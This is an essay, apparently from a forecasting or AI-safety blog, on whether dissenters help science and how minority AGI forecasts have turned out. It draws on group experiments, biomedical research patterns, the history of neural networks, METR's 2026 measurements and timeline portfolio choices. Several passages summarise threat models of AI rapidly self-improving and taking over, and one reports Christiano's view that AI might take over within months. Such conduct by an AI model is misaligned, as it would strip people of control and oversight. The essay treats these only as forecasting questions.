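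Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts, but told each other whom they preferred and hired that person. Groups split two against one did as well as groups in which all three members had different favourites.

The evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is fairly weak. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and earlier experiments had found little or no benefit. In a similar 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups with conflicting preferences found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with one dissenter succeeded 5% of the time and unanimous groups never did.

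The benefit of a dissenter who is right looks better established, but it may partly reflect who the dissenters were. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues couldn't assign students to hold the correct opinion, so they used students who had chosen the best candidate despite misleading information. These students may have been better judges or more persuasive than the others.

Groups generally struggle to pool what their members know. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among their members.

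More communication isn't always better. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems. They varied how efficiently information could travel between the competitors, who adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This resembles Wu's simulated groups, which could do better when their members didn't all copy the best solution immediately. Working apart for a while may therefore help people who are searching for something new, even though people need to talk when they already hold the necessary facts between them.

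### What scientists choose to work on

A scientist who pursues an unpopular idea may risk years of work, far more than a student risks by disagreeing with two others for half an hour. Biomedical scientists seem to take such risks less often than would be best for their field. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues represented biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, linking any two that appeared in the same article or patent. They analysed millions of articles from three decades and found that scientists mostly studied molecules close in the network to those already known to be important.

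They then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies for uncovering the network. Cautious research works well in a new field, where many experiments are likely to reveal a new link. In a mature field, new links are harder to find, and the most efficient strategies take more risks and look for more distant connections. Real fields instead grew more cautious as they aged.

This computed optimum is the most efficient way to discover links, but not necessarily the best way to help patients. A scientist who returns to a well-known cancer protein might have good medical reasons. But drug development shows a similar pattern. *The clinical trials puzzle* describes a model that closely reproduces the number of drugs aimed at each protein. In the model, the habit of returning to proteins that others have already tested leads to only about 21 new targets a year, and 175 drugs, or 17%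 of the total, target the same protein.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined whether taking risks benefits individual scientists. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), scientists were six times more likely to do repeat research than to create a new link between chemicals, and this ratio stayed stable for 25 years. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. Winners of the Nobel and other major prizes introduced new molecules and links much more often than other scientists. Foster and colleagues still think that the extra rewards don't make up for the extra risk. Their comparison leaves out risky projects that never led to a published paper.

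The ambitious chemists in Kitcher's example divided themselves almost perfectly between two methods because each wanted the prize. Real biomedical scientists also compete for prizes and citations, but they crowd into similar projects. One difference is that failing didn't threaten the careers of Kitcher's chemists, whereas a young researcher who needs to publish regularly will prefer a project that is likely to produce a paper.

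Eminent scientists may also discourage new approaches without trying to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 of their subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never collaborated with the scientist published almost 9% more. Within five years, the increase offset the decline.

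Most of the new contributors came from other fields. They worked on problems close to the dead scientist's own but drew on a different literature. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, who didn't appear to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer outsiders also seem to have entered when the subfield was close-knit, or when the dead scientist's main collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

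This evidence is stronger than most because the subfields were chosen based on a scientist's death, not on whether dissenters had succeeded there. However, high citation counts don't show that the newcomers were right or that the dead scientist was wrong.

A close-knit research community may be less reliable as well as harder to enter. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* compares tens of thousands of published claims about drugs and genes with the results of large-scale experiments. Claims agreed with the experiments less often when they came from centralised, overlapping groups of researchers who shared methods and background knowledge. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people who work the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

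### AI tools and the range of research

AI tools might make the crowding worse. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; since accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other researchers and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and AI use was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI research seemed to concentrate in areas with plentiful data.

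A 4.6% contraction is small, and most of the evidence concerns older machine-learning methods. Hao and colleagues describe their results for large language models as preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. Both findings could be true, since each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same data.

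AGI forecasters are probably drawn to plentiful data too. METR's measurements of coding tasks are easy to extrapolate, whereas Jones and Tonetti had very little data on the automation of ordinary work.

### The researchers who stayed with neural networks

AI's best-known mavericks worked on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of the simplest networks, and most AI researchers went on to write programs that followed explicit rules. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 and worked on neural networks anyway. He believed the brain learns by changing its connections and that a machine should be able to do the same.

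In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Interest grew for a few years, then faded again in the 1990s as other statistical methods did better. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), many researchers thought deep networks, those with many layers, needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance.

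The people who continued had a few patient backers. Yann LeCun spent most of the 1990s at AT&T's research laboratories, where he trained networks to read handwritten cheques. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2004 the institute started a programme, led by Hinton, that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others with similar interests.

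In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its top five guesses missed the correct label 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Within a few years deep networks dominated machine learning, and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

Hinton and his colleagues were right about the general approach but wrong about some of the details. From 2006 they promoted preparing a network one layer at a time before the main training, but AlexNet worked without this step. They also needed other people's work, including graphics chips designed for video games and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs assembled by Fei-Fei Li's team. A group in Switzerland had already won image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011, so deep learning would probably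 have succeeded without Hinton, though perhaps later. Success would have been much harder if everyone working on neural networks had given up. The approach survived in several small groups that could build on each other's work, which fits Kitcher's point about critical mass.

Persistence did not help most other researchers in the field. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who were active at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. After AlexNet, those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less impact. Scientists who were already successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Many of them were presumably as persistent as Hinton, but they worked on methods that were being displaced.

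### The mavericks nobody remembers

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, so his story is easy to find. Most people who spend a career on an unpopular idea that fails leave much less of a record. Douglas Lenat is an exception. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he worked on it until he died in 2023. Like Hinton, he had conviction, a team and decades of funding. Cyc found some commercial uses, but language models acquired a far wider range of common sense by learning from text.

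Stories like those of Hinton and the geologist du Toit can't show that supporting mavericks is a good bet, because judging a strategy only by the cases that succeeded is survivorship bias. To avoid it, someone would have to list everyone who stuck with a rejected approach, without knowing who was right, and then count the successes and failures. No such count seems to exist for AI or for science in general.

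The unknown number of failed mavericks matters a lot. Suppose a vindicated maverick is worth 50 times what it costs a field to support one maverick for a career. Supporting mavericks is then worthwhile if more than one in 50 turns out to be right. If historians can name five successes, the true rate could be one in ten, with 45 forgotten failures, or one in a thousand, with 4,995.

Some of the studies above avoid part of this problem. Foster and colleagues counted ordinary papers as well as famous ones, though they missed projects that never produced a paper. Bao and colleagues selected scientists by their work before AlexNet, not by how their careers turned out. But Bao and colleagues chose machine learning because a revolution had happened there. In a field where the promising new method failed, the scientists who had ignored it might look wise.

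### From large sciences to a small field

In biomedical science, a few successes may make up for thousands of failed projects. AGI forecasting is a much smaller field, and forecasters are trying to predict something that will happen once. Even if risky research is better on average, a field that supports three or four mavericks could easily end up with none who are right. It would be safer to support people whose work is useful even if their forecast is wrong, such as someone who measures how quickly companies automate tasks.

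The hidden-profile experiments apply to forecasting only when forecasters know different things, as they sometimes do. Staff at AI companies can see how much AI speeds up their own work, and economists know more about why businesses are slow to adopt new technology. A dissenter who shares such knowledge contributes more than one who draws a different conclusion from the same METR report everyone else has read, though the second dissenter may still prompt others to check their reasoning. The students in the experiments also had an advantage that forecasters lack, because the experimenters had told them that their combined information was enough to identify the best candidate.

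Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields structured differently from the life sciences. Still, a few groups produce many of the detailed AGI forecasts, and an outsider might hesitate to challenge those groups. The finding about replication is probably more relevant, because several of the groups rely on the same measurements.

Nemeth's results suggest that forecasters would think harder about a slow takeoff if they heard the case from someone who believed it, such as Erdil, than if a colleague were assigned to make the same arguments. But her participants heard the dissenter in a single discussion. People who work on AI safety may hear the same objection from the same person for ten years, and they may stop paying attention even if that person is sincere.

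## How have minority forecasts about AGI turned out?

Colleagues who have stopped listening to a dissenter may start again if the dissenter's earlier forecasts come true. A forecast with the wrong date can also be useful if it gives other people an idea or a test they later use. The most accurate minority forecasts about AI and the most useful tests mostly came from different people.

### Shane Legg's forecast for 2028

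At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, left his forecast for human-level AI unchanged for another year. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. This was early for the time. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. In a larger survey of AI researchers in 2016, the 50% date was about 2061.

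The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that collects failed forecasts, counts Legg's as a failure because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But Legg had thought there was a 90% chance of that. Interpolating between his figures puts only a little over 40% of his probability before the end of 2026, so his forecast is still open. The absence of AGI so far is consistent with his forecast, though it fits one centred on 2060 slightly better. The evidence in Legg's favour is how much AI has improved since 2011.

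The archive's older entries are clearer failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Simon was a leader of his field, so his failed forecast is weak evidence about mavericks, but it shows that confident early forecasts were wrong for decades before they started to look good. Because the archive includes only failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

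Legg still gives a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. This is a much bolder forecast now than it was in 2011. Someone who held his 2011 probabilities and learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 should have cut the chance of arrival by 2028 to about 20%. Legg must therefore regard recent progress as strong evidence for an early date.

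Legg is also more specific about the threshold. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could do everything human minds can, including inventing scientific theories, three to six years after that. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his forecast has slipped to the early 2030s.

Legg's one intermediate prediction was slightly early. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No single system had learned all four by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022 but couldn't process sound.

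His influence is clearer than his accuracy. He co-founded a company to build the AGI he had forecast, and the leaders of its competitors later came to share his view. Time reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "human-level" AI within two to three years of August 2023, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought AGI possible in four or five years. By August 2026, when Amodei's three years ended, no AI matched skilled people at nearly all cognitive work.

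### What Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. Most AI researchers at the time thought human-level AI was decades away. The essay may have seemed less strange to the few people who were already extrapolating the progress of language models, but nobody recorded what they would have predicted.

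*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three years | 19 | 9 | 7 |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* graded just over half of the scenario's predictions as correct, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Even a good forecaster would be expected to become less accurate further ahead, which is a reason for caution about the later years of any such scenario. The reviewer spent roughly an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions were easy to judge, such as companies spending their money on refining existing models instead of training bigger ones. Others, such as a newsfeed algorithm that nudges people away from hate speech, would have needed proper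 research.

Other readers have been even more impressed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo that "he got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but the restrictions came in late 2022 and the Diplomacy result in the same year. The wave of AI propaganda he expected had not appeared. Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

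These reviewers could all count how many predictions came true, but they couldn't compare that with how many a well-informed person with longer timelines would have got right. Kokotajlo wrote a story without probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was overconfident. But the story was specific enough to grade, unlike most writing about AGI.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the same format for AI 2027, published in April 2025, and have graded that too. The scenario claimed that AI in 2025 would begin to work more like an employee, especially at coding, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* judged this claim "fairly accurate". People who reject the team's conclusions can also use the scenario as a test.

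### The panels were slower

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters and experts about AI and other risks. One question was about the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Williams notes that the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and that it happened in July 2025. The experts had put it at 8.6%.

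One miss doesn't discredit a panel, because unlikely things happen, but it is evidence about which forecasters to trust more. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the same event at least a 16% chance and Paul Christiano 8%. Neither they nor the superforecasters thought a gold medal likely, but someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and the superforecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about seven to one on this question, because he gave the actual outcome about seven times the probability. By the same reasoning, they should favour him over Christiano by only two to one.

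One result at those odds could be bad luck, but similar misses followed. Todd compared forecasts, including his own from the LEAP panel, with results over the 18 months to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
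| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
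| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters: none | None |

Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Some did much worse. Fortune's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* appeared in April 2024, but 2025 ended without such a system. In Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk again expects AI smarter than any single person within about a year.

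Expert panels haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions about achievements such as winning at poker. The surveyed researchers had predicted six of them too early and six too late, and most of their errors were small. The run of underestimates is therefore recent and coincides with a change in the rate of progress.

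Todd traces his own errors to the speed-up in progress in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the earlier, slower one. The hedge was reasonable, but following the faster trend would have worked better. He also made an arithmetical mistake about benchmarks. When AI improves steadily, a score may double from 10% to 20% in the time it once took to go from 2% to 4%, but he had expected it to rise to only about 12%.

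Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance of one of the Millennium Prize problems being solved by the end of 2027. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in July 2025 predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later AI solved the first of the problems, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

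The last row of the table is the exception to the pattern. Forecasters who thought AI would change the economy slowly have been right so far, but many of them, including Todd, underestimated AI's abilities. So doubts about AI's abilities and doubts about its economic effects need separate scores.

### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the best-known argument about takeoff speed on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a program that rewrites itself could go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or hours. He thought a small team might build it, because the decisive step was a few deep insights about intelligence. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans went to the moon.

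Hanson thought this put too much weight on a few insights. He believed that intelligence consists mostly of a vast number of small, useful pieces of knowledge, and that no single project would accumulate enough of them to overtake everybody else. He expected new abilities to spread through trade and copying. He noted that no small group had kept for itself the gains from earlier jumps in economic growth, when people took up farming and then industry.

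He compared those earlier jumps and estimated that the next one might shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected computer copies of human brains to cause it, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson's account of how AGI would be developed has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Large companies built today's systems by training them on enormous amounts of text, which cost more than any small team could afford, and several of these companies compete closely. Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of knowledge, but he praised Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense, and was wrong about how AI would get that knowledge. Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens once AI can improve itself, so nobody could test it for most of the following two decades.

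Hanson's dates look much worse. From about 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5–10%, from which he extrapolated that human-level ability was another two to four centuries away. Accuracy and usefulness need separate scores, because a planner who took these dates seriously would have done nothing about AI, but would still have learned something by asking Hanson's question about whether a single project could pull ahead.

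### Paul Christiano's four-year test

By 2018 many people in AI safety took a fast takeoff for granted. Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued in his essay "Takeoff speeds" that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse one, and people would already be using it. He therefore expected AI's effects to build up over several years.

He turned this into a test by defining a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky describes. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at roughly 3%.

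Christiano was right that useful but limited AI would come first. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots years before anyone claimed to have AGI, and AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars. But his test was about total output, which has barely changed.

If AGI is close, Christiano's prediction is getting harder to fulfil. Suppose the economy first doubled within a single year in 2029. For Christiano to be right, it would have to double over an earlier four-year period, the latest being 2025 to 2028. If it grew 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. The prediction would still hold if superintelligence took a long time to affect the economy, but Christiano did not base it on such a delay.

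Slow growth in 2026 doesn't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who expected AI to have little effect on GDP until shortly before it took over. Economists who think AI will spread slowly also expected little effect, so all of them can take the same growth figures as confirmation.

Even if the four-year prediction fails, the essay gave people on both sides something to measure. Christiano, a leading defender of slow takeoff, also founded the Alignment Research Center, and the group there that tested AI models later became METR. METR's measurements are now the main evidence against slow takeoff.

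### Ege Erdil's moving dates

Erdil's forecasts are the hardest to grade because nearly all of them concern dates that haven't arrived. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. Although these thresholds differ slightly, his date moved about five years earlier in a year and a half, which suggests but doesn't prove that his original forecast was too late.

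Erdil's reasons have held up better than his dates. When Tadepalli argued in November 2026 against expecting superintelligence in 2027, he relied on two of the limits Erdil had described, real-world data and computing power for experiments. These limits have not stopped progress so far, but nobody has yet shown that an AI better than human researchers could do without the data or the computing power.

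### What METR measured in 2026

For most of this time, people argued about takeoff without any data from inside a company whose AI was helping to build better AI. METR gathered some over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its researchers studied Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They found that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

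In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must account for all the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of the total, they must now advance three times as fast, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds.

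Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, which makes the speed-up in labour the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for other causes of some of the acceleration, she estimates a speed-up of two to three times in methods, which implies four to nine times in labour. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. This is close to what Anthropic's staff had informally reported, but far higher than the figure Tadepalli calculated from OpenAI's survey.

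The measurement is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

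In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Two weeks later METR published its measurements of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. The length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The results were much weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that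 METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data on work inside AI companies seems to show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The original AI 2027 scenario's figure was more than 110 times what either company observed.

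A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real-world task lengths also doubled every four months, they would reach the extrapolated level about 20 months late. That delay would matter a lot to somebody planning for 2027 but hardly at all to somebody who expects AGI in 2045. Naam also reports a more damaging finding, that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, although four months is a short period from which to judge.

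AI 2027 looks too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Naam finds it far too optimistic about task length. Todd, citing its creators' assessment, says events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which would put reality two to five months behind after a year and a half. The largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's result puts AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario.

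### Which slow-takeoff claims are in trouble

"Slow takeoff" covers several predictions, and the evidence from 2026 bears on them differently.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not speed up AI research much until it can do most other work | METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | Probably wrong |
| Capabilities will keep improving at the rate of 2019–2023 | Task lengths doubling about twice as fast since 2024 | Wrong |
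| No small project will suddenly overtake everyone else | Several large companies lead | Right so far |
| Economic effects will lag well behind capabilities | No large change in GDP or employment | Right so far |
| The economy will double in four years before it doubles in one | Ordinary growth | Open, and unlikely if superintelligence comes by 2028 and acts quickly |
| Work without checkable answers will hold AI back | Weak results on judgement; Naam's data from real work | Open, with some support |
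| Superhuman AI researchers will not quickly produce superintelligence | None | Open |

Whether the forecast of gradual progress is right depends on how large a jump would count against it. In early 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview, two months after its previous leading model. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated from benchmark scores that the length of task AI could handle had risen from 12 hours to 87, nearly three doublings, which put it about half a year ahead of the trend. The jump surprised people who were planning month by month, but it was far smaller than the one Yudkowsky had imagined, which was equivalent to decades of progress happening at once.

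Tadepalli pointed out that METR's report has no bearing on the last row, so someone whose doubts were always about that step has no strong reason to change their mind.

### The people who changed their minds

Many moved from their earlier positions anyway, including Patel, and Christiano moved furthest. In 2018 he expected several years of visible warning, but by November 2026, Mowshowitz reports, he thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One that experts now thought superintelligence possible as soon as 2027. The article's title, *'I was seriously wrong'*, quotes one of them. Like Christiano and Patel, these experts changed their views because AI is speeding up AI research and might start a runaway loop.

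Cotra, whose 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, had been revising her forecast for longer. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete day-long software tasks half the time. The best model METR had measured by then could do so for tasks of about five hours. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her prediction was much too conservative. She considers METR's report on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

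Mowshowitz was unimpressed by some of these conversions. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months, so he thought people should have changed their forecasts earlier. If he is right, the METR report mainly made them willing to believe something they already had evidence for. A dozen conversions in November would then count as roughly one piece of evidence, since nearly all of them cite the same report.

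People can also change their minds too readily. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to later dates. Only ten months later, he moved it back to 2027. Anyone who reorganised a research programme after the first change would have had to reorganise it again after the second.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, said on a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2009 that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admits that he should have taken seriously the chance of a civilisation-altering change within a decade. He had ignored the early dates because he was so uncertain, not because he had predicted a late one, and it is very hard to learn from such a vague forecast.

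### Good mavericks, or one good bet?

Legg, Kokotajlo and the company leaders who came to agree with them all expected bigger computers and better training to keep making AI more capable. Their forecasts succeeded because this shared belief turned out to be right, so they count as one result rather than several. The record is good evidence for extrapolating trends in AI, but weak evidence that people who disagree with the majority tend to be right.

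Other minority forecasts did badly over the same period. Hanson's estimate that AGI was centuries away looks wrong, and so does Marcus's dismissal of AI mathematics. A funder who had supported every forecaster with an unusual date would have paid for many forecasts that were too early or too late, including Musk's.

The best argument for mavericks from this history is that listening to several of them can help even if none is accurate on every question. Around 2011, a reasonable observer could not have known whether to trust Legg or Hanson, since both were well informed and each disagreed with most AI researchers. An observer who listened to both would have learned from Legg to take the 2020s seriously as a possible date for AGI, and from Hanson to expect competition between large projects. Each was badly wrong, or at least unproven, on the question where the other was most useful.

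But a minority's discoveries help the wider group only if others use them, as the majority did in Pöyhönen's simulations. Kokotajlo published in 2021, and by 2023 the heads of leading AI companies were publicly predicting human-level AI within a few years. Yet most of the profession had not used whatever the short-timeline minority had discovered. In December 2024, the typical AI researcher still thought AI would need about thirty years to solve the kind of mathematical problem that it solved in 21 months.

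## How much AI safety work should assume long timelines or a slow takeoff?

Listening to both Legg and Hanson doesn't settle what AI safety researchers should work on. It may be useful to have some researchers who believe that AGI is far away, but they aren't needed for work that pays off only if it is. If every AI safety researcher gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, they would all give it a 30% chance of taking longer, and some of them could prepare for that without changing their minds. Kitcher's philosopher-monarch would likewise assign some chemists to a less promising method even if they all agreed about the odds.

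A field's portfolio is how it divides its people and money among work that is useful under different timelines. The best portfolio depends on how likely each timeline is and on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that timeline were correct.

### A book that might come out too late

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns against preparing only for the most likely arrival date for AGI. When he wrote it in early 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI as good as top human experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

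Many useful projects take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or working one's way up in government. Ord's main example is writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. Since he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. He had assumed there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

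The 80% is slightly too high, because a book that starts to matter in its fifth year will have little influence if AI transforms the world in the sixth. The figure also depends heavily on the forecast. A writer who gave transformative AI a 70% chance within five years would expect to keep only 30% of the book's value. Ord should choose the book over a quick project if, given enough time, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good, while the other writer should choose it only if it would do at least 3.3 times as much.

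Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is a further reason to prefer quick projects. But he points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI timelines into account. He concludes that people working on transformative AI probably underrate work that needs five or more years.

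Ord's evidence is mostly personal. Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded in 2009 for people who donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Both examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but Ord doesn't count the slow projects that failed.

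Ord also gives advice in case transformative AI arrives late. By 2035, different companies may lead the industry, different people will be in power, and the public may feel very differently about AI. He therefore suggests being less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world and more open to plans that would fail today. He would also avoid statements that could discredit the field if the 2020s pass without transformative AI.

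### Probability times leverage

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) compares leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the first, one of today's leading American companies probably builds transformative AI, and the world has had little time to prepare. In the second, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread through the economy. In the third, China is as likely as the United States to be ahead, and the safety community has had twenty more years to learn and save money.

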